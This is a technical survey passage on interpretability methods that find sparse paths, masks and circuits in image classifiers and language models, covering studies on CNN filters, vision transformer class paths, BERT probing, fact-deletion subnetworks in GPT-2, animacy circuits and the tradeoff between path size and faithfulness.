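As an extreme case, Khakzar and colleagues designed a search to favor dead units. It repeatedly removes the unit with the smallest estimated effect on the output, skipping any that are dead at that step. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures until 10% of the units remained. About 69% of those units had been dead in the full network. This proves that such paths exist, but nobody would normally search for them that way. The figure for distillation guided routing is more informative. About 8% of the units in its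 top tenth had been dead in the full network when every gate started at 1, as Wang and colleagues had set them. Random starting values took the paths further from the units that were originally active.

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking the units by their contribution to the response and keeping the top of the list. One version estimates the effect of removing a unit as its activation times the slope of the output. The other uses integrated gradients, which average the slope as the activation rises from zero to its actual value:

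contribution of unit j = a_j · ∫₀¹ (slope of the output at activation α · a_j) dα

They approximate the integral in 50 steps. The contributions within a layer add up to the network's output minus its output with that whole layer set to zero, so scores from different layers are comparable. A dead unit scores zero in both versions because a_j is 0.

The count of dead units also can't be evidence for the ranking, because the ranking gives them the lowest possible score by definition. Khakzar and colleagues provided better evidence by restricting the network to 2% of its units and generating an image that maximised the response. For a photograph of figs, the paths from both rankings produced figs. The paths from pruning objectives produced something like noise, except for those from distillation guided routing with gates that started at 1.

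The objection is strongest when removing a unit means setting it to zero. If a unit that detects fur is inactive on pictures of crocodiles, setting it to zero changes nothing on those pictures. Mean ablation instead replaces its activation with the average over all pictures. This makes the unit slightly active on every crocodile picture, which may well lower the crocodile score. An inactive unit can therefore belong in the path under mean ablation, because its inactivity is part of the evidence for the class.

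### Predicting a path for each image

Paths computed separately for each picture can vary widely within a class. Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, argue that the paths for two pictures of dogs should consist mainly of the same dog-related units. They also think path size should depend on the picture, since some pictures need more units than others. Their method, GEN-CNP, trains a second network to produce a binary mask from the frozen network's activations.

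Small convolutional blocks, one per layer, first compress the activations to a common size. A shared module then combines all the layers and computes importance scores, and further blocks expand these scores to full size and round them to 0 or 1 to form the mask. The loss is the mismatch between the masked and the full network's predictions, plus a penalty for the size of the mask. It does not reward overlap between the masks for two images of dogs, so Lin and colleagues rely on the shared module for that. Deeper layers hold more information about the class, which the module can use when it scores units in the earlier layers.

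On ImageNet pictures reduced to the size of those in CIFAR-10, the overlap score within a class was 60% for AlexNet, compared with 19% for distillation guided routing. Random paths scored 0.00%, but random sets of any substantial size would have a higher plain intersection over union, so it is safer to use these scores to rank the methods than to read them as percentages of shared units. Lin and colleagues also built a single path for a class by keeping the units that appeared in more than a set share of the masks from some of its pictures, then applied that path to other pictures of the class. In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, these combined paths preserved the network's confidence better than those built from other methods' masks.

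Their results also show how little accuracy can reveal. In VGG-11, paths from Khakzar and colleagues' simpler ranking gave the right label for 99.9% of the pictures, but the probability of that label fell by 95 percentage points on average. With GEN-CNP it fell by 24 points. (Lin and colleagues put the full network's own accuracy at 99.92%, which is implausibly high for ImageNet's thousand classes, so the "right" label may be the one the full network gives.)

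Some of the high overlap between dog paths probably comes from GEN-CNP rather than the frozen network. GEN-CNP trains on the whole dataset and receives the deepest layers as input, so it already has the information that a picture shows a dog when it picks units in the first layer. For AlexNet's first layer on CIFAR-10, its importance scores varied 88% less within a class than the original activations did.

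### One filter with two meanings

A path can also explain a single filter rather than a whole class. Hamblin and colleagues look for the kernels that preserve one filter's response. They score each kernel by its activations times the slope of the filter's response and keep the highest-scoring ones. They tried this on 60 filters in each of several image networks. Some filters kept nearly the same activations with only 0.1% of their kernels, while others degraded quickly as kernels were removed. The 13-kernel path in AlexNet was one of the successes. Its diagram suggests that the filter responds mainly to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although an image generated from the full network makes the filter look far more complicated.

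Another filter, in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, responded strongly to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. (This AlexNet had been trained with an extra penalty that pushes groups of weights towards zero.) The filter may use one computation to detect a visual pattern that both share but people overlook, or it may combine two unrelated detectors.

Hamblin and colleagues searched for one path using only the terriers and another using only the cylinders. As they removed more kernels, the terrier path kept its response to terriers after its response to cylinders had changed, and the cylinder path did the reverse. The two paths used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. Two packed detectors would produce this pattern, since both can build on the same simple edges.

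To check whether any two sets of pictures would produce different paths, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves and searched on each half. The two resulting paths overlapped heavily, and each preserved the filter's response to the other half. The difference between the terrier path and the cylinder path therefore depends on what the pictures show.

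However, separate paths need not mean separate concepts. Hamblin and colleagues also studied a filter that detects circles, using quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations. A path found with one arc worked for arcs of other sizes but not for other rotations, and the paths for two rotations had an overlap below 0.1. The network apparently builds what looks like a single concept, "circle", from separate arc detectors. The same filter responds negatively to right-angled corners, again through separate paths for different angles, which may be how it distinguishes circles from squares.

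### Class paths in vision transformers

Many newer image models are transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts a path of edges for every ImageNet class in two such models. In one, ViT-B, the paths reach near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. They are about ten times sparser than equally accurate paths from EAP-IG, a variant of edge attribution patching that averages the slopes over several steps. The paper calls its paths faithful, but this comparison measures only their accuracy.

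Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tries to measure how well the path matches the model's own decisions. The study, whose evaluation method is called IMPACT, mainly uses DeiT-III, a vision transformer with 12 blocks that labels 83.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Zhang attaches masks at eight places in each block:

| Place in the block | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the two LayerNorms (explained below) | 2 × 768 |
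| Queries, keys and values, from which attention heads compute what to pass between patches | 3 × 12, one per head |
| Attention output | 768 |
| Hidden units of the MLP | 3,072 |
| MLP output | 768 |

This makes 6,180 nodes per block and 74,160 in the whole model.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang trains a mask on pictures of the class and an equal number of other pictures. The search keeps the mask binary throughout training and uses the slope of a sigmoid to update the mask logits ℓ_i. It minimises

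cross-entropy between the path's decision and the model's decision + λ · Σ_i σ(ℓ_i)

with λ = 0.00004. The decision is a yes or no: does the class, say American alligator, get the highest score of all? The path therefore only has to separate alligators from everything else and needn't tell a violin from a guitar. When Zhang trained masks on the correct labels instead, they could learn rules that the model itself doesn't follow. Each removed node takes its average activation, over the validation pictures, at the same patch position.

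### Why the paths need a limit on LayerNorm

A transformer passes its activations through LayerNorm before each attention or MLP step. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned adjustment that doesn't matter here. The list 4, −4, 1, −1 has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.9, so the 1 becomes 0.34. Suppose a mask removes the nodes behind the first two numbers by replacing their activations with their averages, which are both 0. The list is now 0, 0, 1, −1, and its standard deviation falls to 0.7, so the 1 becomes 1.4. The remaining signal is about four times as strong as it was in the full model.

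This lets a few nodes that normally have a faint effect replace many others. The path then looks smaller, but it depends on signals much stronger than any the full model uses. To prevent this, Zhang divides by the larger of the standard deviations in the masked model and the full model. In the example, the divisor stays at 2.9 and the 1 becomes 0.34 again.

Replacing activations with averages can also spread a list out much more than usual. Dividing by the full model's smaller value then makes the numbers in the list extremely large. In a test of the simpler rule, which always divides by the full model's value, nine paths ended up with no nodes.

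Because of this limit, the path depends on the full model for part of its computation and can't run as a separate network. This is acceptable if the aim is to learn which nodes the model relies on, because LayerNorm's rescaling can't amplify the remaining signals.

### How large the class paths are

Zhang measures faithfulness with Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects the agreement between path and model for chance:

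κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the path and the model each classify half of the pictures as "alligator", they will agree on 50% by chance, and an observed agreement of 89% gives a κ of 0.78. If each classifies only a tenth of the pictures as "alligator", chance agreement is 82%, and the same 89% gives a κ of 0.39. Correcting for chance matters for damaged models, which may rarely recognise a class.

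A less faithful path can be smaller, so Zhang compares path sizes at equal faithfulness. For each class, the target is the lowest κ that any of the compared models' paths reaches. Zhang then trims every other path, removing the nodes with the lowest mask logits first, to the smallest size that still reaches this κ. DeiT-III's alligator path had a κ of 0.72 with 16.7% of the nodes. The least faithful alligator path, from a heavily pruned model, had a κ of 0.68, so Zhang trimmed DeiT-III's path to 15.8% of the nodes.

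After trimming, the average class path in DeiT-III holds 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000. The average target κ is 0.69, which corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the pictures if both answers are equally common. Before trimming, the paths agreed with their models on 89% to 90% of the pictures. The choice of nodes matters, since random sets with the same number of nodes at each place agreed on at most 68%.

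The 15.0% depends on the settings and isn't a minimum. Zhang doubled the sparsity penalty and trained new paths, which matched the κ of the trimmed ones with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes in the 18 classes where the comparison was possible. With resample ablation instead of averages, the paths held 19.8% of the nodes. Even the smallest of these paths has thousands of nodes, too many for a person to inspect one by one.

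Zhang also tested whether pruning a model makes its decisions simpler. Language models trained with mostly zero weights have much smaller circuits than ordinary ones, so pruned image models might too. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of DeiT-III's weights with Wanda, which removes those whose product with their input activation is small, and then retrained the rest to recover accuracy. The paths in the pruned models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Their share of the remaining weights was no smaller than before, so they had fewer weights only because the whole model did.

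The increase in nodes is small and has several possible causes. Retraining alone enlarged the paths by 0.24 points. Pruned models also tolerate ablation badly, which could force the search to keep more nodes. When Zhang switched to resample ablation, the increase remained at 70% pruning but was no longer distinguishable from zero at 90%. Without the limit on LayerNorm, the pruned models' paths looked smaller than the original's, though the margin of error for the difference included zero. The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink the paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

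### Repairing a damaged class

To test whether a path contains what its class depends on, Zhang removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without retraining, which reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored only the removed weights that connect two nodes of the alligator path, and accuracy returned to 92%.

Zhang did the same for all 100 classes and measured how much of the fall in the class's log-probability each repair undid. The repair used about 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks. Summed over the classes, restoring a class's own path undid 93% of the fall after pruning with Wanda and 81% after pruning that removes the smallest weights. Restoring weights from other classes' paths, between random nodes, or from outside the path undid at most 42%.

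The table compares the repairs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Wanda and the second for removing the smallest weights.

| Weights restored instead of the class's own path | Damage they undid | Damage the class's own path undid |
|---|---|---|
| Between random nodes | At most 22% | 93% / 81% |
| From other classes' paths | At most 42% | 93% / 81% |
| From outside the path, in the same layers and with similar pruning scores | 8% / 6% | 94% / 81% |
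| The top weights on the best of five class-specific importance scores | 65% / 66% | 95% / 82% |

The third row rules out the explanation that the path merely contains larger weights or weights in more important layers. The fourth row is a harder comparison because its scores also use pictures of the class to find the weights that matter. The path still did better, perhaps because the search evaluated the path's nodes together, while the scores rate each weight separately.

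Restoring weights could also raise accuracy on a class by making the model give that label to almost every picture. The weights chosen by two of the five importance scores had this effect, so Zhang didn't count restoring them as a repair. When a class's own path was restored, the share of other classes' pictures that got its label rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

The repair is stronger evidence than accuracy. An accuracy test runs the masked network under the same conditions in which the search trained the mask, so a path can score well even if the search built a new alligator detector. The repair restores the weights to a pruned model that the search never used, where they have to work alongside everything that pruning left in place. If the full model didn't use those weights to recognise alligators, restoring them should improve alligator recognition no more than restoring an equal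 number from elsewhere.

The test restores about three million weights at a time, so it can't show that each node in the path matters. It also can't rule out that a different path would repair the class equally well. It covers only the original model's paths and one level of pruning, although Zhang obtained a similar result with an older model, DeiT-B. In that model, a class's own path undid 80% of the damage from Wanda pruning, while other classes' paths undid at most 37%.

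Classes with larger paths in the original model tended to lose more accuracy when the model was pruned to 90% and then retrained, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. The link remained when Zhang controlled for six other factors, including the model's original accuracy on the class. For the models pruned with Wanda, however, adding path size to those factors didn't reliably improve predictions of accuracy loss for held-out classes.

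## What paths have been found for grammar, facts and word meanings in language models?

An image classifier has an output for "crocodile", so a researcher can check directly whether a path still gives the right answer, but most concepts in language have no such output. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to fill in missing words and never labels a word as a noun or a verb. To find out whether it distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts each word's part of speech from the frozen model's activations.

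If the classifier succeeds, it may have found the distinction in BERT's activations or learned it from the training labels. A very simple classifier can't learn much by itself, but it also misses anything the activations encode in a complicated way.

### Finding grammar by deleting weights

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush look for a subnetwork of BERT that performs the task, using the hard concrete gates described earlier and a trained final layer. The standard probe trains the same final layer, but puts an extra layer in front of it:

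extra layer = ReLU(LayerNorm(U · Vᵀ · x))

Here x holds BERT's 768 activations for a word, and U and V are trained matrices that together contain about 1.2 million numbers at full size. The mask has one gate per neuron in each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, for a total of 55,296.

Cao and colleagues compared the two probes on three tasks. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation, such as "subject of". Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. As a control, they repeated the comparison on two copies of BERT with random weights. One copy kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them, while the other had random weights in both. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones.

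| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, extra layer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, extra layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, extra layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

On the trained model, the mask scores 3 to 10 points higher than the extra layer on all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also conclude that the mask is worse at learning a task by itself, but only one comparison clearly supports this. On the names task with all weights random, the mask scores 31 and the extra layer 53. In the other five comparisons on random weights, the two probes score within about 3 points of each other, and the mask scores higher in three.

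The control is more useful for judging how much each score depends on BERT's training. With random layers, the mask still tags 87.5% of words with the correct part of speech, because the embeddings identify the word and many words have one usual part of speech. Training the layers adds only 6 points for tagging, compared with 33 for parsing and 20 for names, so the parsing and name masks are much better evidence that the trained layers contain something relevant to the task.

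A stronger sparsity penalty can make it harder for the mask to build an ability from random weights. With 25 times the usual penalty, the score for names fell from 31 to 3 on the fully random model and from 88 to 72 on the trained one. But the stronger penalty didn't lower the parsing score on the fully random model.

### How much information the mask contains

Cao and colleagues also compared the probes at different levels of complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to store the trained parameters. Each gate takes one bit, and each parameter in the extra layer takes between 1 and 32 bits depending on the precision required, so they plotted both extremes. They varied the mask from one gate per matrix (72 bits) to one gate per weight (about 42 million bits), and the extra layer by limiting the number of columns in U and V.

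The mask was more accurate at every level of complexity, even when each number in the extra layer was counted as only one bit. For tagging and parsing, the mask stayed accurate with 72 bits, while the extra layer became much less accurate at around 20,000 bits.

A search with 72 gates can only choose which whole matrices to delete, and 72 bits are far too few to encode the rules of English grammar, so most of the ability must come from elsewhere. Some of it may come from the final layer rather than from BERT, because that layer has 768 trained weights for each part-of-speech tag, which the 72 bits don't include. Both probes train this layer, so the comparison between them is still fair.

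The masks also partly show where BERT handles each task. Cao and colleagues raised the penalty as far as they could while keeping the score within 10% of that from retraining the whole model, then counted the remaining attention weights in each layer. The weights for tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for parsing higher up, and those for names higher still. Tenney and colleagues had found the same order in 2019 by training classifiers on each layer. When the layers were random, the remaining weights were spread evenly, so the order comes from BERT's training rather than from the search.

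These experiments show that a part of BERT, together with a trained final layer, can parse a sentence. Cao and colleagues never tested BERT with that part removed, so the experiments don't show whether BERT uses it to fill in a missing word.

### Deleting a set of facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched GPT-2 for weights whose deletion suppresses a chosen set of facts but leaves other facts and general language ability intact.

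They took the facts from WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases that store facts in three parts, such as (house, IsA, building). A template turns this into "A house is a building", and the model has to predict the last word. Each of the seven WordNet sets has 11 to 19 facts, and each of the three ConceptNet sets has 36 to 40. The search minimises an objective with four parts:

objective = λ₁ · KL(uniform ‖ remaining model), on the target facts
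+ λ₂ · KL(full model ‖ remaining model), on other facts
+ λ₃ · KL(full model ‖ remaining model), on ordinary text
+ λ₄ · average of σ(ℓ_i)

The remaining model is GPT-2 without the subnetwork. KL is again the KL divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities. The first part is smallest when the remaining model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so its predictions carry no information about what a house is. The next two keep its other predictions close to the full model's. The last limits the size of the subnetwork, since a high mask logit ℓ_i puts weight *i* in the subnetwork and so removes it from the remaining model. Bayazit and colleagues set λ₁ to 1.5 and both λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, and raised λ₄ from 2 to 3 during the second half of training. They drew binary masks at random, as Csordás and colleagues had done.

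Without the protection for other facts, the search found an even smaller subnetwork that suppressed the target facts far more strongly but also ruined the model's predictions for the other facts. It is apparently easier to delete everything that completes sentences of the form "A house is a" than to delete only one set of facts.

The table shows results for GPT-2 small (117 million weights), averaged over the WordNet sets. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a word. A perplexity of 100 means the model gives the right word a probability of about 1 in 100.

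| What was deleted | Perplexity on target facts | On other facts | On ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights chosen by the search | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights, same number | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by the search | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons, same number | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The search over weights met the objective, but the search over neurons did not, because it damaged other facts more than a random deletion did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the same neurons contribute to many facts, so deleting a whole neuron can't isolate one set of facts.

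The weight subnetworks had an average sparsity of 98.6%, counting only the weights that the search could mask, which were the large weight matrices in the upper half of the layers. In GPT-2 small, the remaining 1.4% is still about 600,000 weights for fewer than twenty facts.

It is also too strong to call the facts deleted. On average, the probability of the right word fell to about a third of its original value, which was already low. The right word's average position in GPT-2's ranking of possible next words dropped from about 45th before the deletion to about 366th afterwards.

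Three of the sets gave similar results in larger versions of GPT-2. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 256 in the medium model, 5,780 in the large one and 536 in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. On other facts it rose by about 3 in each model. But the search failed in one of the two runs on the medium model for facts about communication, leaving the target facts slightly easier to predict.

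The selectivity is also less precise than it appears in the table, because Bayazit and colleagues removed from the control set every fact that shares an entity with the target facts. If the search targeted "A chart is a map" and deleted all of GPT-2's information about maps, the loss wouldn't show up in the controls.

To test whether the deletion depends on the wording, they tried 20 other templates. Perplexity rose by between 492 and 916 on three sets of facts. But the full GPT-2 small already predicted the facts poorly in these templates, with an average perplexity of 3,231, so the increases were only 15% to 28%.

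A better test used CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-option multiple-choice questions. Bayazit and colleagues found a subnetwork for the facts behind 363 test questions, deleted it from GPT-2 small, and then trained the model on the benchmark's training set. When they trained only a new answer layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 23%, compared with 37% for the full model and 34% after a random deletion. Guessing would give 20%. When they retrained all the weights, including the deleted ones, the model scored 4 points below the full model, while the model with random deletions scored 2 points above it.

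Some of this damage is specific to the chosen facts. When they targeted the facts behind only half of the questions, accuracy on that half was on average 3.6 points lower than on the other half.

### Able to do the task, or needed for it?

Bayazit and colleagues also tried the approach that Cao and colleagues had used for grammar. They trained a mask to find a subnetwork that could express the target facts by itself, with no requirement on how GPT-2 behaves without it. Removing the resulting subnetwork, which was very sparse, suppressed the target facts but also made GPT-2 worse at expressing other facts. The subnetwork therefore probably contained weights that GPT-2 needs to express facts of any kind.

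They then added this goal to their four-part objective, so that the subnetwork had to express the facts by itself and removing it had to suppress them selectively. This protected the other facts again, but sparsity fell by about 4 percentage points, so these subnetworks kept several times as many weights as the original ones, which had kept between 1% and 2%. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that searching for expression alone can find weights that compute the facts in isolation but aren't responsible for them in the full model.

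A subnetwork that expresses a fact by itself is therefore sufficient for it, but the full model may not rely on that subnetwork. If deleting the subnetwork suppresses the fact and little else, the full model depends on those weights for the fact.

Even so, a model can depend on weights that don't store the fact. A search for damaging deletions may find weights that normally suppress an interfering signal, and deleting them could let that signal override the right answer. Comparing the result with a random deletion can't rule this out, because the random deletion wasn't trained to cause this damage.

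Bayazit and colleagues tested whether the suppression was fragile. They reasoned that if it depended on the exact weights chosen, deleting more weights at random should bring the facts back. Small further deletions did not. This makes a fragile obstruction less likely, though a robust one would give the same result.

### A separate mask for each named concept

*Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SparseCBM, which builds a model around concepts that people have named, whereas the methods so far look for a concept in a model that is already trained. SparseCBM extends the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores a few named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone.

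For restaurant reviews, the concepts are food, ambiance, service and noise, and the answer is a rating on a five-point scale. People labelled each review as positive, negative or unknown on each concept. Training has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole language model, along with the layers that score the concepts and the rating, on both kinds of label.
2. For each concept, estimate how much the loss would rise if each group of weights were removed, and keep the weights that matter most.
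3. Predict the rating by running the text through each concept's subnetwork and adding up the weighted concept scores.

The estimate in step 2 can't use the slope of the loss, as edge attribution patching does, because the slope is close to zero once training has finished. Tan and colleagues use the curvature instead:

rise in loss ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ · H · Δθ

Δθ is the list of changes to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss. Removing a single weight *w* with curvature *h* raises the loss by about ½ · h · w², so even a large weight can be removed with little effect if the loss is flat in its direction. With four concepts, each subnetwork may keep at most a quarter of the weights. This would leave room for four separate subnetworks, but the method doesn't require them to be separate, and they do overlap.

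Step 1 uses the concept labels to change all the weights of the backbone, the underlying language model, so the backbone doesn't stay fixed. It is less clear whether step 2 also changes the weights it keeps. In the main text, step 2 only multiplies the fine-tuned weights by a mask, but the formula in the appendix also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones removed.

In a later stage, Tan and colleagues keep the weights frozen and correct mistakes by changing the masks. When the model gets a concept wrong, they score each weight using the gradient of its mask entry. They remove the lowest-scoring 1% of weights from the subnetwork and restore the highest-scoring 1% of those outside it. This improved accuracy, but it requires the right label for each mistake, so it amounts to further training on the test reviews.

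Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion weights and report that the masked versions match or beat ordinary concept bottleneck models. This shows that a quarter of a fine-tuned model is enough to judge the food in a review. It remains unknown whether the model had a path for food before fine-tuning. They also did not remove one concept's subnetwork to test whether the model could still judge that concept.

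### People and inanimate causes

BERT, GPT-2 and the models behind SparseCBM are small by today's standards, but researchers have since applied similar ideas to larger models. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) uses activations to find subnetworks for different personality types in Llama-3-8B, and reports that applying them lowers scores by at most 1.6% on two general benchmarks. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) still uses a learned mask, trained over attention heads while the model stays frozen. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring heads at every step instead of using a sparsity penalty, and updates the scores with the straight-through trick.

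*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* is the most detailed recent search for a single word meaning. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle rank edges with EAP-IG, the variant of edge attribution patching described earlier, instead of learning a mask. They studied GPT-2 small and three newer models with three to four billion weights: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the verb. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for an inanimate cause, such as a storm. Another language model, GPT-5.4, supplied the vocabulary, and 9,532 pairs passed checks for plausibility and token length. They measured the studied model's average score for about 450 nouns for people, minus its average score for a similar number of inanimate nouns. This difference should be positive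 for "inspected" and negative for "flooded".

The models got both signs right on only 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. For each model, Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs it got right, so their circuits explain only correct answers. They used 500 clear-cut pairs for the search and the rest for testing.

For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, the score is

score = (z′_u − z_u) · average slope of the loss with respect to v's input

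where z_u is the output of node *u* on the "inspected" sentence and z′_u is its output on the "flooded" sentence. The slope is averaged over points between the two, in case it happens to be close to zero at one end. The search then keeps the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

To test a circuit, Punzo and colleagues run the model on the "flooded" sentence but give the circuit's edges their signals from the "inspected" sentence. If m is the measurement above, then

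faithfulness = (m_patched − m_flooded) / (m_inspected − m_flooded)

A value of 1 means that changing the signals on these edges moves the model's preference as far as changing the verb does. For each model, the chosen circuit is the smallest one tried that reached 0.85. The last two columns of the table show how much of the full model's faithfulness remains after the reverse test, which disrupts a few edges and leaves everything else intact.

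| Model | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness | Faithfulness without the top 20 edges | Without the most damaging other 20 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Qwen's circuit uses the smallest share of its model's edges, 1.74% compared with 7% to 13% in the others, but GPT-2's has the fewest edges. Random sets with the same number of edges recovered almost none of the preference, and repeated searches on different samples found mostly the same edges.

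The study therefore provides evidence that the circuit is sufficient to shift the model's preference from inanimate causes to people, and that the model depends on a small core of it. The rest of the circuit also matters, since no model reached the threshold with just 20 edges, but its parts are less essential.

The core roughly shows how the models make the choice. The two kinds of verb are already distinct in the embeddings. The first MLP block receives this information and has little direct effect on the output, so it probably prepares the information for later MLP blocks, which push the scores towards people or inanimate nouns. Attention heads seem mainly to move information between positions. In Llama, it appears to go from the verb to "by" and then to "the", where the model predicts the next word. The heads attend to almost the same positions in both sentences, so the difference must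 be in the information they move.

The name "animacy" is broader than what this circuit handles. The animate nouns are all people, not animals, and the two sentences in a pair differ only in what kind of cause the verb suggests. To see how far the circuits generalise, Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentences from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, such as "Amanda was respected by some". They also replaced the nouns with names of people and of things such as places and products. The table shows how often each circuit made the right choice, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

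| Model | New sentences, same nouns | Same sentences, names | New sentences, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The full models score 100% in the middle column because Punzo and colleagues again kept only the pairs that each model got right.

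The BLiMP results are hard to interpret because the correct word in each of those sentences refers to a person. A circuit that always favoured people would score 100%, and one that always favoured things would score 0%. GPT-2's 95% could come from a constant preference for nouns that refer to people, and its 5% from a constant preference for names that refer to things, regardless of the sentence.

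The original sentences with names are a better test, because each pair calls for opposite answers. On these sentences, the circuits chose correctly 69% to 89% of the time, but their faithfulness ranged from 0.91 in Llama to 0.53 in GPT-2. So in GPT-2, the edges that account for most of the choice between "engineer" and "storm" account for only about half of the choice between names.

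## How much accuracy is given up for a smaller path?

For each model, Punzo and colleagues reported the smallest animacy circuit they tried that had a faithfulness of at least 0.85. A threshold of 0.95 would have given a larger circuit and 0.7 a smaller one, and no property of the models makes 0.85 the right threshold. Every search for a concept path involves a similar choice between size and accuracy. Researchers choose how many parts to keep if they rank them, and usually choose the sparsity penalty λ if they learn a mask.

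Researchers can measure how much accuracy a smaller path gives up by repeating the search with many values of λ, the weight on path size, and plotting each path's score against its size. If the search found the best mask for every λ, raising λ would never enlarge the path or lower its loss, so the plot would show accuracy falling steadily as the path shrinks. Real searches often miss the best mask, so their curves are less regular.

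The curve also differs from concept to concept. Hamblin and colleagues measured it for 896 filters in the AlexNet they had trained with an extra penalty on groups of weights. When they kept half of the kernels, every filter's activations still correlated above 0.99 with the originals, but when they kept a fifth or fewer, the correlations varied widely. A fixed cut-off, such as 1% of the kernels, would give an excellent path for one filter and a poor one for another.

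### Why the curve can jump

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a simple example of a penalty that skips most of the curve. Suppose a search can choose any *x* between 0 and π/2, with

loss = cos x, size = sin x

Every size from 0 to 1 is available, including 0.5, which has a loss of 0.87. But minimizing the loss plus λ times the size never gives a size of 0.5, whatever the value of λ. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the size is 1 and the loss is 0. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the size is 0 and the loss is 1.

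For a fixed λ, combinations of size and loss with the same objective value lie on a straight line. Minimising the objective means finding the lowest such line that still touches the curve, and that line can't touch a point above the line joining two others. This is why no penalty selected the mask with units A and B in the three-unit network. That mask's loss was 0.252, above the value of 0.239 at the same size on the line joining the one-unit and three-unit masks.

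If a path shrinks from 3,000 parts to 400 after a small increase in λ, the network may therefore still have good paths between those sizes. A researcher can look for them by setting a target size, as Bhaskar and colleagues do. In the example above, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right solution at every target they tried, although they had to damp the changes in the penalty to do so.

Setting a target sparsity also saves training runs. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs to find a penalty that removed half of a network's weights. The method in their 2022 paper, *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, reaches a chosen sparsity in one run. The paper also reports that two small changes to the hard concrete method make residual networks sparse without ruining their accuracy, so the earlier failure on these networks probably didn't come from a basic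 flaw in random masks. However, both papers train the weights as well as the mask.

### Scoring the whole curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid choosing a single size. They measure faithfulness as

f = (m(path) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here *m* is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to a corrupted input, and "empty" means that every part is ablated. A path with *f* = 0 recovers none of the preference, and a path with *f* = 1 has the same preference as the full model. They measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute two areas:

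CPR = ∫₀¹ f dk, CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f| dk

where *k* is the share of edges kept. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) rewards a high score, and CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) penalises any difference from the full model. If *f* were 0.8 at almost every size, CPR would be about 0.8 and CMD about 0.2. If *f* were 1.2, CPR would rise to 1.2, but CMD would still be 0.2.

Attribution and learned masks did best on the benchmark's circuit task. But paths with less than 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range of *k*, so they have little influence on either area. For someone who wants a path small enough to read, the left end of the curve is more useful than the areas.

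### Category paths in AlexNet

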